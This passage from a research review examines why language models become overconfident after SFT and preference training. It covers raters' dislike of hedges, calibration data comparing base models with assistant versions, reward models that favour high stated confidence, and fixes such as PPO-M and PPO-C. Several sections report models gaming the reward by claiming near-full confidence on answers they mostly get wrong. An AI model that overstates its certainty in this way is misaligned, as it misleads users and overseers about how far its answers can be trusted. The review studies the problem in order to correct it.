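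The other datasets suggest that $h$ varies with the subject and the audience. Reddit users preferred unqualified answers. Raters in PRISM, whose conversations covered topics such as abortion and religion, marked down firm opinions. They also didn't want the model to avoid the subject, and favoured substantive information in a neutral tone. Raters in Community Alignment were almost indifferent to whether a recommendation was conditional on the reader's circumstances. A developer who mixes such datasets will train the reward model on conflicting preferences.

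Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers newer models. It analyses about 50,000 head-to-head votes, cast up to June 2026, in which people in the UK and US compared 51 models. Prolific recruits participants for online studies, including several of those described here, so it has a commercial interest in the value of human ratings. In its analysis, votes depended most on substance, meaning how well an answer achieved the user's goal. An answer one standard deviation better on substance had 28% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for the overall strength of the models. One standard deviation more flattery raised the odds by 12%, and greater length didn't help.

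Prolific's own test gives little support to its suggestion that the choice between two answers of similar quality may depend on whether one commits to a recommendation instead of hedging. A language model proposed several features to explain people's choices, including commitment to a recommendation. When the researchers scored the features without knowing which answer had won, adding them made predictions of those choices slightly worse.

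According to the report, surface qualities decide more comparisons as models become more alike in substance, with their share rising from 6.6% towards 9%. Even a mild dislike of hedging could matter more in those comparisons than when one answer is plainly better.

### Hedges on the right answers and the wrong ones

None of this evidence isolates the effect of a hedge. Poelitz and colleagues came closer in an experiment where 210 people judged recorded games in which a human helper and an AI put together a puzzle. The helper described a piece, and the AI, which alone could see the available pieces, placed one and reported what it had done. Participants estimated whether the AI had chosen the right piece, then decided whether to accept the move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction.

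Every group saw the same moves, but the AI's messages differed. One group read the original messages, which were often vague. A second group also got a precise description of the piece. For a third group, the researchers added hedges to the messages for about half the wrong moves and none of the right ones, which they could do only because they knew the answers. A fourth group saw the same kind of hedge wherever the AI's reported uncertainty was high.

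Only about 36% of the moves were right. The last column uses that share to work out how many moves of both kinds each group accepted:

| Messages | Apparent confidence (0–100) | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | All moves accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.5 | 79.0% | 78.3% | 79% |
| With description | 85.7 | 78.6% | 57.1% | 65% |
| Description, hedges on wrong moves only | 58.5 | 73.7% | 36.4% | 50% |
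| Description, hedges based on the AI's uncertainty | 56.6 | 60.1% | 50.2% | 54% |

People who read the original messages accepted right and wrong moves at almost the same rate, so in effect they caught no errors. The descriptions helped people reject wrong moves without making the AI sound less confident. Well-placed hedges helped further, bringing people's judgments of the moves about level with those of a group who could see the board.

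The most useful messages had the lowest overall acceptance rate and the vague originals had the highest, so a model rewarded for acceptance would learn to write vague messages. Much of the drop in acceptance came from $c$, because people who can check a move can also reject it. When people are credulous, rewarding acceptance can therefore favor vague messages as well as confident ones.

The fourth group shows the harm of misplaced hedges. The AI's uncertainty was a poor guide, since 69% of the moves it flagged were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves. Acceptance of wrong moves fell from 57% to 41% when they were hedged, a drop that wasn't statistically significant. For right moves, it fell from 87% to 49%, though the 49% is a rough figure because only 13 right moves received a hedge. Still, the result gives no sign that people could tell a needless warning from a useful one.

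People can prefer an answer without accepting it, however. Someone who reads that the AI is unsure has good reason to check the move, and may be glad of the warning. Zhou and colleagues found that a hedge cut reliance by 77 points in their user study, but that raters chose hedged text only 9% less often than plain text. Preference training uses choices between answers, so the smaller figure is the better guide to $h$. On that evidence, raters do punish hedging, but much less than the drop in reliance would suggest.

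### When the guidelines favour humility

Raters' choices also depend on what developers ask for. Hosking and colleagues told the people scoring quality to use whatever criteria they thought important, so the scores could reflect personal taste. When Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained the assistant InstructGPT from GPT-3, they told raters to reward epistemic humility, which means admitting the limits of one's knowledge. They suspected that this was partly why the model hedged too much. Raters may have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model may have learned to do the same.

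In the approval model, this is a negative $h$. Ouyang and colleagues conjectured the explanation but didn't test it by training a second model under different guidelines. If they were right, developers can reverse the penalty on hedges by changing what they tell raters.

That wouldn't by itself produce a calibrated model. InstructGPT hedged even on simple questions. Raters have to recognise which answers are doubtful for training to favour hedges on those answers only. The crowdworkers who missed most of the errors in assertive answers would have struggled to do that.

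## At which stage of training does overconfidence appear?

Raters' choices shape a model mainly through preference training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes earlier and involves no comparisons between answers. If a model is already overconfident after SFT, raters' excessive trust in confident answers can't be the only cause. If overconfidence appears only during preference training, the cause could be that trust, raters' dislike of hedges, or the way training amplifies small preferences.

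Human writing habits can also produce overconfidence during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Someone who knows the capital of Palau writes "Ngerulmud" without a hedge, and a model that imitates thousands of such answers may learn to write just as plainly about capitals it doesn't know. This can happen even if nobody ever approves a wrong answer. Overconfidence already present after SFT would therefore count against learned persuasion as the full explanation, but it wouldn't rule out human influence.

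### The first comparisons

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report made the problem widely known with calibration plots for multiple-choice questions. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense summarise the finding, base models are reasonably well calibrated on such questions, and later training worsens their calibration even when it improves accuracy. The plots show only the base model and the finished model, so we can't tell from them how much of the decline in calibration came from SFT and how much from RLHF.

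A year earlier, Kadavath and colleagues had run a quick experiment on a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The model looked very miscalibrated, which didn't surprise them. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem, and the same setting worked on several separate tests.

That temperature roughly indicates the size of the effect. If training had only sharpened the model's probabilities, it would have raised each one to the power of 2.5 and rescaled them to sum to 1, which turns a probability of 70% on a two-option question into 89%. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that a temperature change couldn't correct.

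Later results suggest that a single temperature often isn't enough. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) predict a separate temperature for each token, because the shift in calibration after RLHF varies. They report that this improves calibration by 10% to 50% or more over earlier methods on three benchmarks.

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, the chat version of Llama-2-70B generally did worse than its base model on both ECE and AUC, which is higher when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Sharpening the model's probabilities by raising them all to the same power would mostly preserve the ranking of answers by confidence, so sharpening alone doesn't easily explain the drop in AUC. But the chat version had been through both SFT and RLHF, and either could be responsible.

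### Base models and finished assistants

The gap is also large in newer models. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tested base models and their official assistant versions on MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice benchmark. These are three of the seven pairs:

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, assistant | ECE, base | ECE, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
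| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Accuracy hardly changed, so the error must come from higher confidence. If nearly all of the gap is overconfidence, the assistant version of Gemma-3-27B was about 96% confident in its answers on average and got fewer than half of them right. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%.

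Only severe sharpening could do this. Suppose a model gives 40% to its top option out of four and 20% to each of the others. To bring the top option up to 90%, training would have to raise the probabilities to a power of about 4.75, compared with the 2.5 that Kadavath and colleagues' correction implies. The comparison is rough because the 40% is an average over many questions and the models and tests differ.

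Hu and colleagues also reduced the overconfidence by blending the assistant's weights with the base model's. For Llama-3.1-8B, a blend of nine parts assistant to one part base had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074 on a set of reasoning tasks, compared with 0.198 for the assistant alone. Accuracy was about the same, at 51.0% for the blend and 50.7% for the assistant. Most of the overconfidence could therefore be removed without losing accuracy on these tasks, which fits the idea that it is a side effect.

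Assistants also receive their prompts in a chat template, which marks who wrote each part of the conversation. Earlier researchers had tested assistants only in this format, so the template itself might have caused some of the overconfidence. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense separated the two. They tested Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, each in two sizes, on MMLU, a test with four-option questions from 57 subjects. They gave the assistant versions the questions once as plain text and once inside the template. Averaged over the six models, the ECE was:

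| How they measured confidence | Base model | Assistant, plain text | Assistant, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each answer letter | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Verbal scale | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Assistant training added an average of 13.1 percentage points to the error on the answer letters, and the template added another 2.7, about a sixth of the total increase. The effect of training varied widely between models. Without the template, training added only 2 points for the larger Llama model but 32 for the smaller Gemma model.

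In the bottom two rows, base models already did badly when the researchers asked them to state their confidence, and assistant training made them worse at it. Pretraining gives a model useful answer probabilities but doesn't reliably teach it to report them. It is therefore too simple to say that calibrated base models become overconfident assistants.

These figures aren't comparable with those from MMLU-Pro, because Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense counted confidence in all four options, three of which are always wrong. For the assistant version of Gemma 3 27B, they found an ECE of 0.25 on the answer letters, about half what Hu and colleagues found on their harder test.

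### More confidence in an answer that looks like the model's own

The chat format affects confidence in another way. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense placed one of a question's answer options in either the assistant's or the user's part of the conversation, then asked the model how likely that option was to be right. Average confidence was higher when the option appeared as the assistant's own answer, by 16 points with P(True), 18 with a stated percentage and 27 with the verbal scale.

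The model hadn't chosen the answers presented as its own. Each question was paired with all four of its options in turn, so three quarters of these answers were wrong. A model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the average total was between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the assistant's answers, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

The same pattern appeared on open-ended questions and in GPT-5.2, a closed OpenAI model, where the difference was 8 to 22 points. Sycophancy would have the opposite effect, making a model more confident in the user's answer. The researchers suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence for it, since otherwise it would have given a different one.

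A model could learn this in pretraining, since people who state an answer in ordinary text usually go on to defend it. Preference training might strengthen the pattern if raters dislike assistants that doubt themselves. This experiment can't separate the two possibilities because base models have no assistant's turn in which to place an answer.

Comparisons of base models with assistants also can't identify which stage causes overconfidence. Hu and colleagues use "instruction tuning" for any training that turns a base model into an assistant. The assistant versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma have been through several stages, and their developers haven't released all the data. A paper that attributes overconfidence to instruction tuning may therefore be describing the combined effects of SFT, preference training and correctness-only rewards.

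### Why imitation should preserve calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues offer a theory of which stages should do harm. Take all the questions on which a model gives its favourite answer a probability of $q$, and suppose the answer is right on a share $a$ of them. Now multiply the probability of the favourite answer by $e^{\tau}$ and rescale. Apart from a constant, the average loss becomes

$$-a\tau + \log\big(q e^{\tau} + 1 - q\big)$$

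The slope of the loss at $\tau = 0$ is $q - a$, the model's confidence minus its accuracy. Unless the two are equal, a small adjustment to confidence lowers the loss. If the model is 70% confident and right 60% of the time on questions with two answers, lowering its confidence to 60% cuts the loss from 0.696 to 0.673.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove the general result that, when answers are grouped by meaning, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. They then assume that training makes any such adjustment that lowers the loss and is easy for the model to learn, though they have only partial proofs of this. The assumption is also conditional, because a model can adjust its confidence in "Paris" from the first word on only if it can predict how likely it is to end up answering "Paris". That prediction is easy for a question about a capital city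 but hard for a long calculation.

SFT minimises the same loss as pretraining, so the theory predicts that SFT will preserve calibration. It makes no such prediction for RLHF, DPO or training with correctness-only rewards, though it doesn't rule out calibration in those cases. The optimum for RLHF and DPO depends on the reward, so the model's confidence need not match how often its answers are right.

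The researchers ran more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and maths questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small ones did about as well as large ones. Many assistant versions were overconfident, though not on every task. When assistants wrote out their reasoning, they were underconfident on grade-school maths and overconfident on competition maths.

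A useful comparison covers Mistral-7B, an open base model from the French company Mistral, and two models trained from it. One went through SFT only, and the other, Zephyr, went through SFT and then DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were better calibrated. Because all three share the same base model, this is better evidence than any comparison of a base model with a finished assistant, and it indicates that most of the miscalibration comes from preference training.

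Credulous human raters may not have caused Zephyr's overconfidence. Its developers describe their method as distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of other models, so its preference data may reveal little about human raters. The DPO stage could have caused the overconfidence by sharpening the model's probabilities, whoever chose the preferred answers.

### SFT can do damage too

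Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that supervised fine-tuning alone made calibration significantly worse, the opposite of what the theory predicts. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families on Tulu3, a public collection of instructions and example answers, and tested them on MMLU. They used no preference training, so no rater in this experiment chose between a confident answer and a hedged one.

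The two results may be compatible. A low loss guarantees calibration only on questions like those in the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect their theory to fail on, for example, a test built around common misconceptions. The example conversations used in fine-tuning don't look much like MMLU questions, and Huang and colleagues attribute the worse calibration to this mismatch. They argue that fine-tuning makes a model's internal features less diverse, which weakens the guarantee on unfamiliar questions.

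Overfitting is another possible cause. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the good calibration of base models partly to developers stopping training before the loss on new text starts to rise. Developers who make many passes over a small set of example answers could train past that point. The model would then become too sure of the exact wording it had seen, even with the right loss function.

Huang and colleagues reduced overconfidence with label smoothing. Ordinary SFT trains a model to give the next token in an example answer a probability of 100%. With a smoothing rate of 0.1, the target is about 90%, with the rest spread evenly over the vocabulary, so approaching 100% no longer lowers the training loss. Smoothing improved calibration with little effect on accuracy, but it helped the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models much less than the 8-billion-parameter one. Because smoothing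 would lower a model's confidence whatever had raised it, the rise in confidence after SFT is better evidence about the cause.

Jang and colleagues found similar damage when they asked models to produce answers in set proportions and measured the distance between the requested mix and the actual one. A model that answers A every time when asked for 70% A and 30% B has a distance of 0.30. Over five such tasks, the average distance rose from 0.20 in the base version of Mistral-7B-v0.3 to 0.45 in the instruct version, which is publicly described as trained with SFT but not RLHF. The rise was smaller in Llama-3.1-8B, which did go through RLHF, from 0.19 to 0.34.

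Olmo 2 gives a view of each stage, because its developers have released the full training pipeline:

| Stage of Olmo 2 | Average distance from the requested mix |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After SFT | 0.321 |
| After DPO | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning with a correctness-only reward | 0.442 |

SFT accounts for about two fifths of the total increase, DPO for slightly more, and the correctness-only reward for the remaining 15%. When the researchers enlarged SFT's change to the weights by a quarter, the distance rose from 0.317 to 0.410. A coding version of Qwen2.5, trained on trillions of additional non-instruction tokens, did no worse than the base model, so further training alone doesn't explain the increase.

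These tasks have no right answer, so the figures don't measure calibration. A model that can't produce a random mix on request might still give sensible probabilities for facts. The results also vary by task. When asked for a 70/30 split, the instruct version of Llama came closer than its base model (a distance of 0.02 compared with 0.15). The claim that the Mistral model had only SFT relies on the company's public account.

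SFT doesn't always make calibration worse. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested LLaVA and Qwen-VL, which handle both images and text, before and after fine-tuning. Calibration worsened on some sets of questions about images but more often improved. These models were still learning to connect pictures with words, so they may have gained more from fine-tuning than a text model that can already answer most of the questions it is trained on.

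Raters can also influence SFT indirectly, because developers often take example answers from an existing assistant, and those answers reflect whatever its raters rewarded. A model trained on them could inherit overconfidence from raters who never saw its own answers. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense cite a 2023 study in which Zhu and colleagues name instruction tuning and synthetic data as main causes of miscalibration.

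Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that raters' credulity alone makes answer probabilities too extreme. They also pose a problem for the sharpening formula, which requires a reward and so doesn't apply to SFT. Imitation itself seems to concentrate a model's probabilities before anyone compares two answers, perhaps through overfitting or because the example conversations differ from the test questions.

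### When strengtheners overtake hedges

The evidence on wording points more firmly to preference training. Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3, which they identify as a base model (davinci), an SFT model (text-davinci-002) and an RLHF model (text-davinci-003). The base and SFT models used more hedges than strengtheners, but the RLHF model did the reverse. The base versions of Llama 2 also used more hedges, while the chat versions, which had been through both SFT and RLHF, tended to use more strengtheners.

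Only the GPT-3 comparison separates SFT from RLHF, so the claim that wording changes during RLHF depends mostly on one family of models from 2020 to 2022. OpenAI never published the full training data for these models, and they may differ in more than training stage. For Llama 2, SFT could have caused the whole reversal.

The reversal doesn't appear in every model. The smallest Llama 2 chat model, with 7 billion parameters, used more hedges than strengtheners even after RLHF, and so did Claude Instant, a lighter version of Anthropic's Claude. Claude 2 used the two fairly equally. These differences may come from model size or from the instructions developers gave their raters.

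Most of the prompts in this experiment asked for certainty markers, and without such a request only about 5% of answers contained any. The result therefore shows which kind of marker a model tends to use when asked for one, but it doesn't show that RLHF removed hedges the SFT model would have used in ordinary conversation.

Hosking and colleagues' comparison of Llama 2 with Cohere's Command offers weaker support, because both models had learned from preferences. Command learned from scores for a fixed set of answers, while Llama 2 wrote new answers during training and received rewards for them. If training caused Llama 2's more assertive tone at equal quality, the reason may be that it was rewarded for answers it wrote during training.

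The sloe gin example from Hosking and colleagues suggests that RLHF may have done something other than raise assertiveness. Llama 2's tone changed much more than Command's in response to the hidden instructions. When told to be cautious, Llama 2 warned about harmful or illegal activities and recommended a licensed distiller. When told to be assertive, it praised the drink and offered to guide the reader, but still advised consulting a medical professional before drinking alcohol. The researchers suspect that RLHF taught the model to look compliant in ways that made it less useful.

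The hedges that matter for calibration express doubt about a fact, as in "I think it's Nouakchott." Warnings such as "Consult a medical professional" are about possible harm instead. A model can add many warnings and still state every fact without qualification, so anyone who counts both as cautious phrases could mistakenly conclude that RLHF made a model less overconfident.

### Do probabilities and wording change for different reasons?

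Both bodies of evidence show changes at preference training. Zephyr's probabilities got worse with DPO, the GPT-3 models' wording reversed with RLHF, and Leng and colleagues found that stated confidence clustered at the top of the scale after either method. One cause could in principle explain all three results, since a model that had become more certain of its answers might express that certainty in its wording.

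Sharpening alone can't produce the reversal in wording, however, because it would strengthen the SFT model's preference for hedges. Suppose an SFT model uses a hedge in 60% of the answers that contain a marker and a strengthener in 40%. Sharpening this distribution by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them gives 69% hedges and 31% strengtheners. To reverse the order, the reward has to be higher for strengtheners than for hedges.

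A mild dislike of hedges among raters is enough to explain the reversal, even if they missed no errors. If their choices split 54% to 46% in favour of strengthened over hedged text, as Zhou and colleagues' figures suggest, the reward gap is about 0.16. At $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of that size multiplies the odds of a strengthener by five, and the same model would end up using strengtheners in 77% of its marked answers.

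Raising the temperature also seems to affect answer probabilities and wording differently. Kadavath and colleagues found that it largely restored the calibration of a model's answer probabilities, but Zhou and colleagues report in an appendix that it didn't remove the preference for strengtheners. The models and tasks were different, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it is what we would expect if training had sharpened the answers and separately shifted the preferred wording.

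Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made probabilities more extreme in several experiments, yet the SFT version of GPT-3 still preferred hedges. This suggests that overconfidence has at least two causes. One is the concentration of probability, which can begin during SFT and continues in later stages. The other is a shift away from hedges, which appeared during preference training in the GPT-3 comparison. Learned persuasion could explain mainly the second, but so could raters' simple dislike of hedges.

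This evidence is limited because it comes from different models, and none of these studies measured both answer probabilities and wording in the same model after every stage. The small Llama 2 chat model would be a good one to test, since it still preferred hedges after RLHF. If its answer probabilities turned out to be badly overconfident, that would show that a model can have overconfident probabilities without preferring confident wording.

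Olmo 2 would allow a fuller test, because researchers can download the model at each stage of training, along with the data. They could give every version the same questions, record the probability of each answer, and count hedges in replies to ordinary requests. They could also train two copies of the SFT model on the same preference data, one only to imitate the answers that raters chose and the other on the full pairs through DPO.

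With data like those Zhou and colleagues examined, a copy of the model trained to imitate the chosen texts should hedge in roughly 4.5% of similar texts, the same rate as in the chosen texts. If the copy trained with DPO hedged far less, the difference would come from the comparisons between chosen and rejected texts, since both copies would have learned from the same chosen texts.

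## Do reward models pass the bias on to the trained model?

In RLHF, raters' choices affect the language model only through the reward model. Raters' mild dislike of hedges can therefore change how the trained model writes only if the reward model learns to score hedged answers lower and training then steers the language model toward higher scores. Either step could weaken or strengthen the bias.

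### From raters' choices to reward scores

Zhou and colleagues tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project and examined the preference data behind it, so we can compare what raters chose with what the model learned. They gave the model questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with replies that opened in one of 30 common ways. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

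Raters' choices put the three styles in the same order as the reward model's scores, but their mild preferences would justify a score gap of only about 0.18 between plain and hedged text. The reward model's gap is 5.89, which would correspond to raters choosing the plain version 99.7% of the time.

The test probably exaggerates the bias. Each reply was only an opening, such as "I think it's", and never named the capital. A reply that stops after "I'm not sure" looks like a failure to answer, which raters have good reason to mark down. The scores show that this reward model ranks the three styles as raters did, but they don't reliably show how much a hedge would lower the score of a complete answer.

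### High confidence scores on identical answers

Leng and colleagues used complete answers and varied only the confidence attached to them. They took pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models in which each prompt comes with a better answer ("chosen") and a worse one ("rejected"). A prompt asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 10, and the researchers added a random low or high rating to the end of each answer. They compared four conditions:

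| Condition | The reward model compares | It should prefer |
|---|---|---|
| No ratings | Chosen answer with rejected answer | The chosen answer |
| Reversed | Chosen answer rated 0–3 with rejected answer rated 7–10 | The chosen answer |
| Chosen answer twice | The same chosen answer rated 7–10 and 0–3 | The high rating |
| Rejected answer twice | The same rejected answer rated 7–10 and 0–3 | The low rating |

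They tested a reward model built for PPO and a model trained with DPO, whose probabilities imply a reward. Without ratings, both models separated the chosen answers from the rejected ones well. In the reversed condition, both gave the rejected answer the higher reward much more often. When the two answers were identical, both consistently gave the higher reward to the copy with the high rating, even if the answer was a rejected one.

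The last condition is the most informative because preferring high confidence on a bad answer can only be a mistake, whereas on a good answer it is reasonable. The texts were otherwise identical, so neither length nor content can explain the preference.

The source of this preference is less clear. Leng and colleagues note that reward models' training data generally lack confidence scores, so raters can't have directly taught the models to prefer "Confidence: 9" to "Confidence: 2". The models may have generalised from raters' dislike of hedges expressed in words, or they may have learned in pretraining that high scores usually go with good things.

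### When a hedge costs more than an error

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer reward models have the same problem. It covered five models, including the OpenAssistant model and the model then ranked first on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. The questions came from four collections covering maths, general knowledge and reasoning. Each answer was written in a direct form ("The answer is...") and a hedged form ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...").

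An unbiased reward model that can do the task should rank the four possible answers in this order:

1. right and direct
2. right and hedged
3. wrong and hedged
4. wrong and direct

The order treats a needless hedge as a small fault and a wrong answer as a larger one, and gives a wrong answer some credit for its warning. The reward models mostly departed from it:

| Reward model | How often it preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer | Fall in accuracy when the right answer was hedged |
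|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 27–39% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 2–10% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 3–24% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 6–63% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 1–10% | 27.1 points |

The middle column gives the lowest and highest rates across the four collections. The AllenAI model is the one exception to the general pattern. It preferred hedged wrong answers 63% of the time on one set of factual questions. Accuracy means how often the reward model scored the right answer above a wrong one. Hedging the right answer reduced accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. On maths questions, the Skywork model based on Llama preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged right one almost three quarters of the time.

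The OpenAssistant model had the smallest fall, partly because it was already near chance on some of these tasks. Among right answers that it ranked correctly, it scored the direct version higher only 64% to 79% of the time. This is another reason to doubt that a hedge lowers its score for a complete answer by nearly six points.

The figures in the middle column make the bias look larger than it is. A reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so if hedging lowered every score by just 0.01 points, the direct version would win 100% of the comparisons. The fall in accuracy is a better measure of the bias because it shows how often the hedge lowered the score more than the error did.

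The reward models could have favoured confident answers even if the tone didn't make them miss errors. Suppose a reward model gives a right answer one point more than a wrong one and deducts 1.5 points for a hedge. A hedged right answer then scores half a point less than a direct wrong one, even though the model deducted a full point for the error. In the approval model, this is a high hedging penalty $h$ with no effect on the error-catching rate $c$. To find out whether a confident tone also lowers $c$, researchers would have to check whether the gap between right and wrong answers is smaller when both are direct than when both are hedged.

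We also can't trace the newer models' bias to human raters, because people and AI systems together curated the preference data for the Skywork models, and Fein and colleagues tested the finished reward models without measuring how often the underlying data favoured direct answers.

### How a small bias grows

As an illustration, suppose raters choose the hedged version of an answer 46% of the time, about as often as in the data Zhou and colleagues examined, so that a faithful reward model scores it about 0.16 lower. If a model hedges a share $s$ of its answers before training, the optimum of the RLHF objective changes that share to

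$$s' = \frac{s\,e^{-0.16/\beta}}{s\,e^{-0.16/\beta} + 1 - s}$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the exponential is about 0.20, so a hedging rate of 50% falls to $0.20/1.20$, or about 17%. The result depends heavily on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Hedging rate at the optimum, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 42% |
| 0.1 | 17% |
| 0.05 | 4% |
| 0.01 | about 1 in 9 million |

At $\beta = 1$ the model hedges exactly as often as raters chose the hedge, but at lower values it hedges far less often. Leng and colleagues started their PPO runs with $\beta$ at 0.05 for one model and 0.01 for another, so the settings in the bottom rows are plausible, though real runs may stop before reaching the optimum.

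The effect of a given $\beta$ also depends on the scale of the rewards. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out that multiplying every reward by some number has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by that number. Reward models differ greatly in scale. In Fein and colleagues' tests, the average gap between chosen and rejected answers ranged from 2.8 to 20.2 points among the four newer models. The same $\beta$ would restrain training much less with a reward model at the top of that range than with one at the bottom.

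Developers sometimes skip reinforcement learning and instead generate several answers and keep the one the reward model scores highest. A tiny bias can remove most hedged answers here too. Suppose half of a model's answers are hedged, all are equally good, and the reward model always slightly prefers the unhedged ones. A hedged answer is then chosen only if every candidate is hedged, which happens one time in 16 when there are four candidates.

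### What happened to the trained models

Leng and colleagues supply the main evidence on trained models. They tested models on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and found that stated confidence clusters at the top of the scale after PPO or DPO.

In their main experiments, however, ordinary PPO didn't reliably make calibration worse. They trained Llama3-8B from its SFT version and tested it on six sets of questions, both with direct answers and with written reasoning. PPO lowered the ECE of the model's stated confidence in nine of the 12 comparisons, although the paper summarises PPO's effect as worse calibration. For Mistral-7B giving direct answers, ECE rose on five of the six sets, but by less than two points each time.

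One reason is that PPO often made the models more accurate. On grade-school maths with written reasoning, Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and its ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. Confidence was close to 100% on every answer both before and after PPO, so most of the drop in ECE came from higher accuracy.

Another reason is that the prompts in these runs didn't request a confidence rating, so the reward model's bias towards high ratings had no ratings to apply to. A further version added that request to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts and kept the original reward model. On grade-school maths with direct answers, this version was right 10.5% of the time and had an ECE of 0.895. Accuracy and ECE add up to exactly 1, as they would if the model claimed full confidence in every answer. Its confidence also did no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

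The clearest sign that the reward model passes its bias on is that, with the same starting model and reward model, stated confidence rose to the top of the scale when training included confidence requests. On CommonsenseQA, average confidence can't have been above 93% in the SFT model or 94% after ordinary PPO, but the version trained with those requests averaged about 99.7%. The change was smaller in Mistral-7B, which the researchers trained with a stronger KL penalty and a lower learning rate.

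### Repairing the reward model

If a biased reward model causes overconfidence, correcting it should reduce the overconfidence while the rest of training stays the same. Leng and colleagues tested this with a method they call PPO-M, which fine-tunes an existing reward model on pairs of identical answers with different confidence ratings. The loss for each original pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(R(\text{chosen, high})-R(\text{chosen, low})\big)-\log\sigma\big(R(\text{rejected, low})-R(\text{rejected, high})\big)$$

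The first term is lower when the reward model scores the chosen answer higher with a high confidence rating than with a low one. The second is lower when it scores the rejected answer higher with a low rating than with a high one. A reward model that ignores the ratings has a loss of 1.39. One that adds a point for every high rating has a loss of 1.63, because the bonus raises the second term more than it lowers the first. One that adds a point for high ratings on chosen answers and subtracts a point for high ratings on rejected answers has a loss of 0.63.

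When the reward model can't identify the kind of answer with certainty, the best bonus for high confidence is the log-odds that the answer is of the chosen kind. The bonus is 1.39 points if that probability is 80%, zero if it is 50%, and −1.39 points if it is 20%.

Their other method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output during training. It removes the confidence rating from the answer, scores what remains, and then computes

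$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5)$$

where $\hat r$ is the score without the rating, $\Delta$ is a running average of such scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 1. An answer that scores 2 earns 3 points in total with full confidence and 1 point with none. An answer that scores 0 earns −1 with full confidence and 1 with none. High confidence therefore pays only for answers that are better than average.

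The results for Llama3-8B with direct answers show how the methods compare. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Version | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CommonsenseQA ECE | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 71.8% | 0.21 | 41.1% | 0.46 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.17 | 46.5% | 0.43 |
| PPO with confidence requests | 77.5% | 0.22 | 44.1% | 0.55 |
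| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.12 | 47.0% | 0.40 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.05 | 44.6% | 0.35 |

The fairest test of the reward model compares PPO-M with the version above it in the table, since both were trained on the same prompts. When the models answered directly, PPO-M had the lower ECE on all six sets of questions for both Llama and Mistral, and accuracy never differed by more than three points. PPO-M also matched ordinary PPO on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, where the Llama versions scored 8.05 and 8.00 respectively.

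The improvement came more from lower confidence overall than from confidence that better separated right answers from wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, PPO-M had an AUC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.51 for the version with the original reward model and 0.59 for the SFT model before any preference training. On grade-school maths without written reasoning, where all versions got about 90% of answers wrong, ECE was still 0.84 with PPO-M and 0.80 with PPO-C.

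Unlike the proper scoring rules for stated confidence, neither repair gives a model an incentive to state its true probability of being right. The PPO-C reward is linear in the stated confidence $s$, so the model does best by claiming full confidence if it expects an above-average score and none if it doesn't, and it never has a reason to state a value in between, such as 70%. Both methods also depend on the existing reward model or preference labels to identify good answers. If raters preferred a wrong answer because they missed the error, PPO-M teaches the reward model to favour high confidence in that answer.

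### Repairing DPO

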